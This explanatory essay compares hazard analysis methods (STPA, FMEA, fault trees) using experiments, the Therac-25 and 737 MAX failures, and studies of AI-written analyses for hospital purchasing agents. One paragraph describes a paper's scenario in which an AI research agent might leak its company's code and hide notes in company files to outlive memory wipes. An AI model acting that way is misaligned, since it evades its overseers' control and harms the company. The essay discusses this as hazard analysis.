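This answers the worry about mislabelled arrows, but not the one about missing boxes. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to keep early diagrams simple by grouping similar controllers, for example by drawing two or three pilots as one "flight crew". An analyst following this advice for the hospitals might draw the 12 purchasing agents as a single box. The scenario would then disappear, because one agent cannot compete with itself for packs. The handbook tells analysts to add detail later, but they would need a reason to split that box. A good precaution is to ask,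 for every grouped box, what would happen if its members all did the same thing at once, or did opposite things.

Thomas says the top-down approach makes results depend less on the analyst, and that in every project so far it has found scenarios that people had previously overlooked. This is encouraging, but some of the earlier work also used STPA, which suggests that the older way of applying it can miss scenarios. Leveson says that in published comparisons with an older method, the STPA teams were often inexperienced and did the analysis badly. If so, those comparisons may underrate the method, but hospital staff drawing their first control structure would be inexperienced too.

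## Choosing a method: what comparisons and repeat trials show

Hospital staff new to hazard analysis would want to know which method works best for beginners, and whether a different group of staff would find the same hazards. Researchers have studied both questions, usually on a small scale, and some of those who tested STPA had an interest in its success.

### Three methods in the hands of beginners

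In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared all three methods with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, most of whom knew little about safety analysis. The students worked in three groups of seven and analysed the software behind train doors, anti-lock brakes and a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. Every group used each method once, each time on a different system. They had two hours of training in each method and then up to two hours to list what the software must do to be safe.

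| Method | Share of all requirements listed | Share of requirement types covered | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | 23% | 40% | 88 |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |

STPA took the longest, but the groups listed about 10 percent more requirements per minute with it than with FMEA, and 45 percent more than with fault trees. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

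The rotation is a strength, because a keen group would have raised the scores of all three methods alike. The scoring is weaker, because each percentage in the first column is a share of everything the groups wrote down, so a longer list scored higher whether or not its entries were correct or important. This puts fault trees at a particular disadvantage, since they are not meant to produce a long list. The comparison is also based on only nine group reports.

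Abdulkhaleq and Wagner predicted that STPA would perform better, and Abdulkhaleq has written a book on using it in software development. The students did not know the hypotheses, which gives some protection against bias. STPA's developers, Leveson and Thomas, say in the *STPA Handbook* that it takes much less time than the older methods, but the students needed 23 percent longer with it than with FMEA. The result might differ for experts working on a large system.

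### One car, two analysts

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, found much less difference. They studied a car system that warns the driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver does not react. Sulaman had already analysed it with STPA. Beer, who had long experience with FMEA, then analysed it with that method, using the same documents but without seeing Sulaman's results. They had not developed either method, and they point out that earlier studies favouring STPA came from people involved in developing it.

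STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA 21, and the two analyses took about the same time. The article lists 13 hazards as shared and nine as found only by STPA. But its matching table shows 11 found only by STPA, because two STPA hazards each correspond to two FMEA hazards. The table gives 30 different hazards in total, of which STPA missed eight and FMEA missed 11.

FMEA found plenty of software errors here, although some advocates of STPA have said that the older methods cannot find them. There was slight support for another of their claims, that STPA is better at finding hazards that come from parts affecting one another. Two of the hazards that only STPA found were of this kind, while none of those that only FMEA found were. STPA also gave more detailed causes.

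With only one analyst per method, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the methods and how much from the two analysts.

### Hazards found and harm prevented

A long list of hazards is useful only if it leads someone to prevent harm, and Google's pilot study of STPA came closer to measuring whether it does. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* reports that in the pilot, which Falzone and Thomas published in 2021, two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a Google service. The defects they found suggested that an analysis at the outset "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

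Four major incidents would easily justify the work, but this judgment was made in hindsight, when it is easier to see that an analysis points to an incident. No other team tried FMEA on the same service, and Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook.

Google evidently thought the results were worth pursuing. It started STPA training in 2021 with a class of 40 staff, and later developed its own course because its engineers did not see how examples such as a crashed Mars lander applied to their software. Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* says the company is adapting the method to make it more practical and efficient. That is good evidence that engineers there find it useful, and weaker evidence that the full method was too slow for them.

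The 2025 paper that describes the pilot also applies STPA to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might try to leak the company's secret code. In one unsafe control action, the agent hides notes to itself in the company's files so that it still remembers its work after the software wipes its memory. The paper concludes that STPA can find causes that less structured analysis may miss. The hidden notes are a good example of such a cause, but the paper does not test STPA against another method.

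None of these studies measured how much harm the analysis prevented. To do that, researchers would have to choose at random which plans to analyse, let people act on the results, and count the losses afterwards. Hazard counts can mislead, because a team that lists ten ways to lose an invoice has found less serious harm than a team that lists one way to kill a patient. The English hospital teams also produced long lists in their FMEAs of two antibiotics, but left out missed doses.

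### Two hospital teams, one topic

Those two teams also give the most direct evidence on whether an analysis is repeatable. Shebl and colleagues recruited them from two teaching hospitals in the same National Health Service trust and had them analyse the same topic separately. Both teams divided the process into the same five main steps. Each then listed 50 failures, but only 17 were on both lists. The teams also gave very different ratings, so they would have told the hospitals to fix different things first.

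Between them, the teams listed 83 different failures, and either team alone would have missed 33 that the other found.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many failures both teams missed. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, put them back, and see what share of the next catch has marks. The second team found 17 of the first team's 50 failures, or 34 percent. If the 50 failures it found were also 34 percent of all failures, the total is about 147, and both teams missed about 64.

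The estimate assumes that every failure was equally easy to find. In practice, both teams would tend to find the obvious ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If the teams described the same failure in different words and nobody matched the two descriptions, the estimate is too high. The figure of 147 is only a guide, but it is a good reason not to treat one team's worksheet as complete.

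The result also changes how to read the car study. Two teams using the same method shared about a third of the failures they identified, while Sulaman and Beer, using different methods, shared at least half of their hazards. The choice of people can evidently matter as much as the choice of method, so a second group is worth having even if it uses the same method.

Analysts do not always measure agreement when they could. In *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy*, two physicists rated each failure separately, but the team then settled on common ratings without formally recording where the two had differed. Those differences would help a reviewer, because a severity rating of 9 deserves more confidence if two people reached it independently than if one of them first gave it a 4.

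### Seven expert teams and an ammonia plant

The hospital teams were new to FMEA's ratings, and specialists might agree better. A European project called ASSURANCE tested this between 1998 and 2001 by having seven teams assess the same ammonia storage plant. The teams came from research institutes, a university, a consulting firm and the British safety regulator. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) compared the results in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*.

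Each team used its usual methods. Two relied on general industry failure rates, four adapted such rates to the plant using fault trees, event trees or both, and one did not calculate frequencies. The exercise therefore shows how closely experts agree, not whether a single method gives the same result when repeated.

All seven teams identified the most important accidents, although their lists differed in detail. They agreed much less about how often those accidents would happen. For some accidents, the highest estimate was more than 10,000 times the lowest. Some of the disagreement had trivial causes, such as one team counting 10 metres of pipe and another 1,000.

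The organisers then gave everyone the same pipe lengths and delivery numbers and asked for new estimates. For seven of the 11 accidents, the estimates now fell within a factor of 100 of one another. For the other four, the highest estimate was still between about 250 and 14,000 times the lowest.

The teams disagreed most about how often a truck would come loose from the arm that unloads it. One team divided this accident into four possible causes, found published data for only one, and guessed the rest. Those guesses largely determined its estimate of about once in 500 years. The other teams' estimates ranged from once in 170,000 years to once in nearly 7 million. Nobody knows which estimate was closest to the truth, and the outlier isn't necessarily a mistake. That team considered causes, such as the truck driving off too early, for which there was no general failure rate to look up.

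The teams agreed more on rankings than on frequencies. With the shared assumptions, all six teams that calculated frequencies ranked the same accident first, a break or disconnection at the arm that unloads ammonia from ships. However, their estimates of its frequency ranged from once in 125 years to once in 77,000 years.

The seventh team counted how many independent things would have to go wrong, and put this accident, which the other six teams had ranked most likely, in its least likely class. Lauridsen and colleagues explain that the team counted the safeguards without considering how strong they were. Ranking minimal cut sets by size has the same weakness.

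The teams also disagreed about how far the harm would reach. One team calculated that if one of the pressurised tanks burst, the gas could kill one percent of the people exposed to it for half an hour as far as 570 metres away. Another team calculated 3,800 metres. Some of the disagreement about the large refrigerated tank arose because the teams defined "catastrophic rupture" differently. Some took it to mean that the whole tank vanished at once, others that the inner tank broke but the concrete wall around it held, and one that part of the roof gave way.

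These results should make the hospitals cautious about the fault trees for the antibiotic plan. With a shared factory, the plan made a shortage about nine times as likely, but experts' estimates for a single accident often differ by more than that. The comparison could still be sound, because a team that uses the same data for both arrangements will make many of the same errors in both, and these partly cancel out. But they do not cancel when the plan changes which causes matter, as it does by dropping a supplier.

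### What an analysis costs

The seven-member student groups in Stuttgart each spent 10 to 14 person-hours on each small system. Real analyses take longer. *STPA for Program Management* (2025), a workshop talk, describes a small STPA of a programme that selects training materials on generative AI. Three people met for about an hour a week for four months, or roughly 50 person-hours. The speakers called the result accurate but not exhaustive.

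Hospital FMEAs have typically taken about twice as long. Published ones averaged eight meetings of an hour and a half with eight people, or 96 person-hours in total. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* reports a six-month trial in hospital care for children and adolescents, where staff had to find time for the analyses alongside their ordinary work. They proposed 19 topics and completed eight. They dropped seven for lack of time, and in three other cases the person in charge did not think an analysis was necessary.

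An AI agent that proposes a new plan every week would soon produce plans faster than staff could analyze them on any of these schedules. The hospitals could do one thorough analysis of how the agent buys drugs, then spend an hour or two on what each new plan changes. Staff would need to repeat the thorough analysis when a plan changes who gives instructions to whom or removes a safeguard that the earlier analysis relied on.

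### A short guide

The kind of plan is the best place to start:

| Kind of plan | Start with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly physical parts, or steps that do not affect one another much | FMEA | Moving the antibiotic to a new refrigerated storeroom |
| A harm that people already fear and that takes a rare combination of events | Fault tree | All 12 hospitals running out at once |
| Many people, companies or AI agents acting on one another's decisions | STPA | Twelve agents ordering from one supplier |

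This advice rests more on how the methods work than on the experiments. All the systems tested in Stuttgart depended on software, and nobody there compared the methods on a purely mechanical system or on a dozen competing agents. The agent's original plan fits all three rows. STPA is a sensible first choice for a plan like that because nobody needs to have thought of the harm to the small clinic beforehand. The hospitals could then draw a fault tree for the worst scenario they find.

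If the staff have only an afternoon, they should narrow the analysis instead of rushing through all of it. With STPA, they could draw the control structure and ask the four questions only about instructions that could affect a patient. With FMEA, they could write down the failures and their effects but leave out the risk priority numbers, because these take the most time and teams agree poorly on them. They would still send every failure that could kill someone to the reviewer.

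If the hospitals have a few days and eight people, they should probably form two groups of four, have each write its own list, and then merge the lists. This takes little more time than one large meeting. Smaller groups may lack some expertise, so each needs someone who knows the wards and someone who knows the suppliers. If the two lists share few items, the staff have probably missed a good deal and should keep looking.

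A reviewer does not always need a probability. If a plan lets the agent outbid a small clinic, it needs a limit on orders whether this would happen twice a year or once in ten years. But if the hospitals have to decide whether a second supplier is worth its price, they need to know roughly how much risk it removes, and a fault tree suits this best. Two people should choose the failure rates separately, and the reviewer should see the range of results as well as the central estimate. When there are no records, as with a new AI agent's mistakes, a calculated probability would be mostly guesswork, and the reviewer is better off with the cut sets or the loss scenarios alone.

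## How a hazard analysis misses harm, and the signs of it

People who read a hazard analysis tend to overlook whatever the analysts left out, just as people who judge a plan by intuition tend to overlook harm that nobody mentions. Analysts can also be much too sure of their figures. Both kinds of mistake preceded the Therac-25 radiation overdoses of the 1980s and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and in each case the analysts' own documents contained signs of trouble.

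### A car that will not start

In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree for a car that fails to start. The full tree had six branches for particular problems (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 delayed trips each branch accounted for. Other participants did the same with a pruned tree that lacked three of the six branches for particular problems.

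Someone who kept the missing causes in mind would have moved those delays to "all other problems". In one pruned tree, which lacked the starting, ignition and mischief branches, the share for "other" should have risen from 0.078 to 0.468, a factor of six. It did not quite double. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the results for students and for professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience on average:

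| Who saw the pruned tree | Branches removed | "Other" in the full tree | What "other" should have become | What it became |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 0.078 | 0.468 | 0.140 |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 0.078 | 0.611 | 0.227 |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 0.060 | 0.441 | 0.215 |

The mechanics moved about 40 percent of the missing delays to "other", compared with 16 percent for the students who saw the same tree. That is a little better than Slovic and colleagues suggest when they call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the gaps as lay people. But the groups of mechanics were small, and they still overlooked more than half of the missing delays in a subject they dealt with every working day.

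Participants attributed the delays from the missing branches to the remaining ones. Among the students, the battery's estimated share rose from 26 to 43 percent when the diagram omitted the starting, ignition and mischief branches. A reviewer who makes the same mistake will give too much attention to the causes in the diagram and too little to the causes it omits.

A second study repeated the result and also found, more worryingly, that leaving out causes made the unwanted event itself seem less likely. Compared with people who saw the full tree, people who saw a pruned tree thought starting failures of any kind were less likely.

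The participants may have assumed, reasonably, that the researchers had listed the most important causes, although the instructions warned that the categories probably didn't cover everything. A reviewer is likely to assume the same of an analyst's list, and will go wrong in the same way if the analyst has missed something.

The researchers also varied how they drew the branches. Adding detail made little difference, but people attributed about 30 percent more failures to the same set of problems when it appeared as two branches instead of one. An analyst who replaced "Supplier A fails" with "Supplier A has a strike" and "Supplier A has a breakdown" would probably make the supplier look more dangerous without adding any information.

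Slovic and colleagues argue that people are insensitive to omissions because they judge how common something is by how easily it comes to mind. Another possibility is that people first divide the delays fairly evenly among the branches they see, and then adjust. This would explain both results, since each remaining branch gets more when others are removed, and a branch split in two gets two shares.

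Whichever explanation is right, whoever draws the tree has a good deal of influence over what the reader worries about. Slovic and colleagues add that people may mislead themselves in this way by casually deciding how to organise what they know.

### What experts tend to leave out

The same chapter lists six ways experts miss a route to disaster. For example, they forget how operators' mistakes can affect a machine, trust current science too much, or fail to see how the parts of a system work together. They are slow to notice harm that builds up gradually. They also overlook single causes that can make several parts fail at once. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran close together.

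Analysts also fail to predict how people will react to a safety measure. Dams and levees make floods rarer, so people build more on the flood plain. When a flood does come, it destroys so much more that the average yearly loss is higher than it was before the dams. This indirect harm can occur even when every dam works.

The hospitals could use these six as headings when they look for missing causes, since headings helped business students think of more aims. The last one is particularly useful for the antibiotic plan. If the hospitals install software that warns of low stock, storeroom staff may stop counting the boxes carefully, even though the warnings depend on their counts.

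### Too sure of the figures

In a 1976 study that Slovic and colleagues describe, Hynes and Vanmarcke asked seven internationally known geotechnical engineers to predict how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it gave way. Each engineer also gave a range meant to have a 50 percent chance of containing the true height, but none of the seven ranges contained it.

If the engineers had judged their uncertainty correctly and independently, this would happen only once in 128 such tests. But they were all judging the same embankment, so one unusual patch of clay could have misled all seven. Experiments with many kinds of people and questions also found overconfidence, with between 20 and 50 percent of true values falling outside ranges that should have missed only 2 percent.

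People's confidence is especially unreliable when they are nearly certain. In one experiment, participants said which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of a million to one or more, they were right 90 percent of the time, which justifies odds of only nine to one.

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated the risk of a nuclear core melting, had the same weakness. Slovic and colleagues point out that its analysts set their ranges by a procedure that experiments had shown to produce overconfidence. A committee that reviewed the study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1978 praised its advances but was "certain that the error bands are understated", though it could not say by how much. It blamed too little data, poor statistics, and inconsistent handling of uncertainty across the steps of the calculation.

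John Holdren, a critic of nuclear power whom Slovic and colleagues quote, made the deeper objection that nuclear plants are so complicated that the chance of a serious mistake in the analysis outweighs the tiny probability it produces. Suppose analysts calculate that an accident will happen once in a billion years, but there is one chance in a thousand that they have missed something and the true figure is once in a thousand years. The overall risk is then about one in a million a year, a thousand times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong.

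Analysts can be overconfident even when they give no figures. According to Slovic and colleagues, engineers typically did not calculate a new dam's probability of failure, although about one in 300 failed when the reservoir first filled. After the Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976, a congressional committee blamed engineers who had been absolutely certain they had solved the problems that arose during construction.

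### Therac-25: software that could not be wrong

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer patients with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six people, some of whom died. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had drawn a fault tree for it before any of the accidents.

Much of the software came from two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, and had run for years without detectable errors. According to Computing Cases' *System Safety*, the analysts therefore assumed that it had no design problems. They did include some computer errors, but they gave "computer selects wrong mode" a probability of four in a billion and "computer selects wrong energy" one in 100 billion, and justified neither figure. Such numbers might describe a random fault in a chip, but they don't apply to a programming mistake,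 which produces the same wrong result every time the same conditions arise.

The years of safe use were also weaker evidence than they seemed. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, report that the Therac-20 contained the same software error implicated in patient deaths at Tyler, Texas. The error did much less damage on the Therac-20 because that machine had hardware interlocks, which are devices that limit harm whatever the computer does. Its record showed that the software and the interlocks were safe together, but the analysts applied that record to the Therac-25, which relied on the software alone.

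The analysis went wrong in its choice of basic events. The analysts treated the computer as a part that either works or breaks, which left out the possibility that it would work as programmed and still harm someone. A reader could have questioned this without understanding the code, because the report stated its assumption about software errors, and nobody could have tested the machine enough to support a figure of one in 100 billion.

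AECL's response to an early Therac-25 accident shows the risk of fixing one cause without looking for others. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL modified the machine at Yakima, Washington, in September 1985. That December, a woman treated on the modified machine developed a striped pattern of reddened skin on her hip. Leveson and Turner say that no one acknowledged the malfunction until after later accidents. They conclude that fixing each software flaw as it emerged did not make the machine safe.

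AECL did a second analysis after the accidents, and *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* describes its methods. The analysts now used an FMEA, fault trees and an outside consultant's inspection of the code. They still used a questionable number, giving every software event the same failure rate of one in 10,000 per hour. They admitted that the results of many of their fault trees depended on the rate they chose.

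Even so, this analysis led to much better decisions. The analysts assumed that if the software caused a problem, it could not also be relied on to stop it. The consultant found no faulty path through the code that controlled the beam's scanning and energy, but the code was complex and time was short, so the inspection gave little confidence in it. Because of that doubt, AECL added interlocks that worked independently of the computer, the most important of ten hardware changes that came out of the analysis.

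A reviewer can apply the same reasoning to a doubtful figure. A plan that is acceptable only if the software fails less than once in a billion hours needs another safeguard. The exact figure matters much less if the plan would still be acceptable with one failure in 10,000 hours.

### 737 MAX: pilots who react in four seconds

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous model, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which brought the nose down by moving the stabilizer, a horizontal surface on the tail. MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle at which the wing meets the air, and one faulty sensor could trigger it. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

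Boeing's analysts had considered what would happen if MCAS moved the stabilizer as far as it could when it should not, and had rated this hazard "major" in normal flight, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). That rating is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and brought less demanding safety requirements. It depended on pilots recognising the problem, acting at once to correct it, and following the right procedure from memory.

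The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, published another review, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). According to the review, Boeing allowed pilots one second to recognise the problem and three to respond. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move it a little over one degree, which a pilot should be able to overcome.

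The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test flights. A test pilot knows which fault is coming and what to do about it, while an airline pilot on an ordinary flight expects nothing to go wrong. The panel found no studies to support the figure, and the three-second part goes back to at least 1968. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even for events they expected. The guidance required manufacturers to justify their assumption only if it allowed less than one second for recognition.

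Boeing tested the hazard in a simulator, but the test reproduced only the stabilizer's movement. On a real flight, a faulty sensor also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB found that neither the tests nor the written assessment covered how all of these together would affect a pilot's judgment.

Three crews faced this combination, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The first, on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, switched off the electric motor that moves the stabilizer, switched it on again, saw the problem return, switched it off and landed safely. The next crew countered more than 20 stabilizer movements in six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few. The Ethiopian crew apparently switched off the motor while the stabilizer was still pushing the nose down, and seem to have switched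 it back on shortly before the crash.

Boeing also changed the software after the main analysis. It first designed MCAS for high speeds and later extended it to low ones. The aircraft entered service with Revision E of the software, but JATR found no documented safety analysis of any version after Revision C, which covered only high speeds. Boeing's pilots tried the new version in a simulator, according to the NTSB, and saw no reason to change the rating. Boeing regarded high speed as the critical case. It also reasoned that repeated activations were no worse than a single one, because the pilots would correct each before the next.

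JATR describes two further shortcuts. When Boeing studied failures of the angle sensors, it examined only the worst combination, in which one sensor stops working and the other gives false readings. It had already rated this combination catastrophic, so it saw no need to repeat the study after adding MCAS. But the new software had made a simpler failure, a single false reading, far more dangerous.

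The other shortcut loosened the limit on how likely an MCAS failure could be. For a failure that Boeing rated "hazardous", the limit was one in 10 million. Boeing counted a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its flight range, so the system itself had to meet a limit of only one in 10,000. The one-in-a-thousand figure came from a flight-test guide, where, in the panel's view, it was meant to help choose which tests to fly.

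The main failure was in rating the severity. The analysts found the hazard but relied on the pilots to limit its effects. Someone with all of Boeing's documents could have seen that the four seconds came from a guide for test pilots, and that the analysis stopped at Revision C. FAA staff could not easily have seen either. They received a summary of the hazard assessment that left important assumptions in Boeing's internal papers, and the summary arrived too late for them to influence the design. JATR also reports a perception that Boeing used these assessments to document designs it had already settled.

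All of this looks more obvious in hindsight than it was at the time. Boeing used the same assumptions about pilots for its other models, and commercial aviation was having only one fatal crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Such an assumption does not mean that an accident is coming, but it was more dangerous in the 737 MAX because so little else could prevent one bad sensor from causing a crash.

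### Five signs for a reviewer

A reviewer can look for the same weaknesses in an analysis of an AI's plan without repeating the work:

| Sign | What to ask |
|---|---|
| The branch for "other" causes is missing or almost empty | How many past incidents had causes that are not on the list? |
| A precise figure has no source | Where did it come from, and would the decision change if it were 100 times higher? |
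| People always notice the problem and respond correctly | Has anyone watched ordinary staff do this without warning them first? |
| The analysts finished after the decision, or studied an earlier version | What can still change, and which version did they study? |
| No finding changed the plan | What would the plan look like if nobody had done the analysis? |

Past incidents are the best guide to how large the "other" branch should be. For the two antibiotics in the English hospital study, the teams' lists missed about 40 percent of the incidents, so the branch should have held that share. When there are no incident records, a second team's list can show roughly how much the first one missed.

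The fault tree for the antibiotic plan has no "other" branch and all its probabilities are invented, so it would do badly on the first two questions. It does better on the last because it led to two possible compromises.

The third sign is easy to miss because the assumption usually looks like a safeguard. An analysis might assume that the pharmacist will borrow from another hospital, but the pharmacist could discover the shortage at two in the morning, with three other drugs running low and nobody answering the phone at the other hospitals. The hospitals could test the assumption with a timed, unannounced drill. Reviewers should also check whether the analysts have counted the human veto as a safeguard. If the analysts rated a hazard as mild because the reviewer would catch it, and the reviewer approves the plan because of the mild rating, nobody has dealt with the hazard.

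To check the fourth sign, the reviewer needs the date of the analysis and the version of the plan it covered. An agent can revise a plan in seconds, so outdated analyses are more common with AI plans than with aircraft. The reviewer should also ask for the full list of assumptions, since a summary like the one the FAA received can leave out the ones that need checking.

Each sign is a reason to ask a question, and a good answer should settle it. A sound analysis of a safe plan may change nothing, so the fifth sign means little for a single plan. It means much more if the hospitals have analysed 30 plans and never altered one. Either none of the agent's 30 plans could be improved, or the staff are writing analyses for decisions they have already made.

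## When AI writes the plan or the analysis

Hospital FMEAs take 96 person-hours on average, so analysing 30 plans would occupy one full-time employee for about a year and a half. If each of the 12 purchasing agents proposed one plan a week, full analyses would take 1,152 hours a week, which is the work of 29 full-time employees. Analysing only what each plan changes would save most of that time, but an agent can rewrite its plan several times in a morning, and the hospitals may need an answer the same day after a shortage notice.

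AI will therefore have to do much of the analysis. This is cheap: *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) reports model fees of tens of dollars for dozens of AI-written analyses. Their quality is much harder to establish, and it varies from one part of the work to another.

### A slot for every question

A language model asked to list a system's unsafe control actions may leave some out without any sign that they are missing. Tetteh and colleagues built an STPA tool to prevent this. The model first lists the losses, the hazards, and the controllers with their control actions. Ordinary software then creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe control action. The model must fill each slot or explain why that combination does not apply. The tool also checks for other faults, such as words too vague to test, like "adequate".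 It will not email a report with errors unless an engineer writes down a reason for overriding the block.

An AI tool for safety analysis can itself do harm, for example by citing a safety standard that does not exist. Tetteh and colleagues therefore applied STPA to such tools and turned the results into rules. Eight rules cover the system around the model, such as keeping a log of every request, and 21 cover how the model should write an analysis. The researchers then gave the tool a description of itself and counted how many of the same rules its analysis produced.

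A strong pair of models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, recovered 18 of the 21 writing rules and all eight of the other rules. A weaker pair, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, recovered 12 of the writing rules and three of the others. Tetteh and colleagues conclude that the models' ability limits the result, but the evidence for this is weak. Both pairs had the rules in their instructions, and the software counted a rule as recovered if certain keywords appeared, which favours long answers. When the weaker pair received a longer description of the same tool, with no new components, it recovered all eight of the other rules.

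The researchers also report that one early result did not replicate. In an exploratory run, the models had covered more of the eight rules as they were given stronger instructions, and covered all eight only with the full set. When the researchers repeated this with settings meant to remove randomness, the weaker pair covered six of the eight with no rules in its instructions and three with the full set. This is a good reason to run any AI-written analysis more than once.

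The rules improved the tool's answers to 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes, such as inventing a citation or omitting a type of unsafe control action. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average safety score rose from 1.03 with no rules to 1.85 with the 21 writing rules. With a general list of principles about being helpful, harmless and honest, it was only 1.05, so hospitals that use such a tool should give it specific instructions. However, the team wrote the rules, the requests and the marking scheme, and no practising safety engineers have scored the answers. The scores also measure only whether the tool avoided certain mistakes, so they do not show how many real hazards it would find.

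### The controller that nobody listed

Tetteh and colleagues also had models from five vendors analyze emergency brakes, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. Given the same instructions, the models identified between 45 (GPT-4o) and 183 (Claude Sonnet 4) unsafe control actions per system.

The slots cannot prevent this variation, because the model decides which controllers and control actions get them. When the models analysed the tool itself, GPT-4o produced 48 entries and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 248. Each control action has four slots, so these totals imply 12 control actions for GPT-4o and 62 for Claude Sonnet 4. Both analyses were complete in the sense that every slot had an entry.

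Filling every slot therefore guarantees that nobody has skipped a question about a listed action. But a controller missing from the list has no slots, so its absence leaves no blanks in the finished table. For example, if the model draws the 12 purchasing agents as one box, it will miss their competition for the same packs however carefully it fills the slots. A full table may even make the gap harder to suspect, since people rarely notice when branches are missing from a fault tree.

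Even a filled slot in the table may not contain an answer. One vendor's model returned eight incomplete responses, which the software recorded as "not applicable". An auditor could trace what had happened, but someone reading only the table might take those entries for the model's answers.

Before the software creates any slots, the hospitals should check the list of controllers against records that the model did not write. The supplier could tell them which accounts have placed orders in the past year, and pharmacists could say who actually makes the decisions when a drug runs low. Two models could also draw up separate lists, but someone needs to compare the entries by meaning, not just by name. An early version of the tool reported total disagreement between models that had used different names for the same controllers.

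### AI and human experts on the same system

*Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with experts at finding ways a program that plans radiation treatment for cancer could fail. Experts had already listed 68 possible failures in one FMEA study of the program and 290 in another. A team of medical physicists, engineers and software developers then used four language models to look for more.

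The models suggested 190 failures. The experts rejected 44 as vague, implausible or irrelevant and removed 67 duplicates, which left 79 that were not in the earlier analyses. Based on the experts' ratings, only three of these had a risk priority number above 125, the threshold for high risk. All three concerned responsibility for checks. Staff might skip a check because they think the program has done it, each person might assume that a colleague has done it, or nobody might be assigned to do it.

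Staff at two South African centres that use the program found these failures plausible, though they said their own procedures made them less likely. Both groups agreed that people could become complacent if they believed the program had already checked everything. A reviewer who receives an AI-written hazard analysis could easily make the same mistake.

The study shows that AI can add to experts' lists, but a second human team might have done so too. In the English hospital study, each FMEA team listed 33 failures that the other had missed. Nair and colleagues did not use a second human team, so nobody knows how many of the 79 it would have found. The experts also chose and repeatedly refined the prompts, so the study measured experts working with AI, not AI alone.

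The models were much worse at rating the failures they had found. Their average risk priority number was 110, against 36 from the experts, mainly because they rated severity and difficulty of detection higher. Part of the gap arose because the team kept the higher AI rating when it merged duplicates. In cybersecurity, however, *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) found that five models rated risks lower, on average, than senior specialists did. Raising every AI rating, or lowering every one, would therefore not correct both errors.

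A much larger test, *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), used 3,000 hazard analyses by engineers in the car industry. It gave nine models situations in which a car produces drive force that nobody asked for. The models had to describe what could happen and who was at risk, then rate how common the situation was, how severe the harm would be, and how well people could avoid it. A fixed table converts these ratings into a safety class, which determines how strict the engineers' precautions must be.

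The models nearly always identified the people at risk, but the best score for describing the chain of events leading to the accident was only 0.20 out of 1. They left out details such as a downhill road or the distance to the car ahead, though the slope is also missing from the paper's printed summary of that case. These omissions matter because indirect harm often depends on circumstances that seem incidental.

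The models did even worse at assigning safety classes. The best score was 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that gives rare and common classes equal weight. A few simple rules with no AI scored 0.171, beating five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Asking the models to reason step by step made one dangerous error more common. They put 41 percent of the cases that needed special precautions in the class that needs none, compared with 14.9 percent without that request.

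Much of the trouble came from judging whether people could avoid the harm. In one case, a pedestrian was crossing 33 metres ahead of a car already slowing down. The engineers thought the driver could easily cope, but a model gave the worst possible rating, which raised the safety class from B to D. Boeing's analysts made the opposite error by assuming that pilots would respond to MCAS within four seconds. A reviewer with little time should check these judgments first in an AI-written analysis.

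AI models may also miss hazards that arise from a combination of mild problems. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) gave five models sensor readings in 60 scenarios. The models almost always recognised the danger when one reading passed its safety limit, but gave no precautionary warning when several readings were high at once and each was still within its limit. The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of these five and may do better. The hospitals could test a new model by showing it the storeroom with overstated records and the late lorry, without telling it that the two together cause a shortage.

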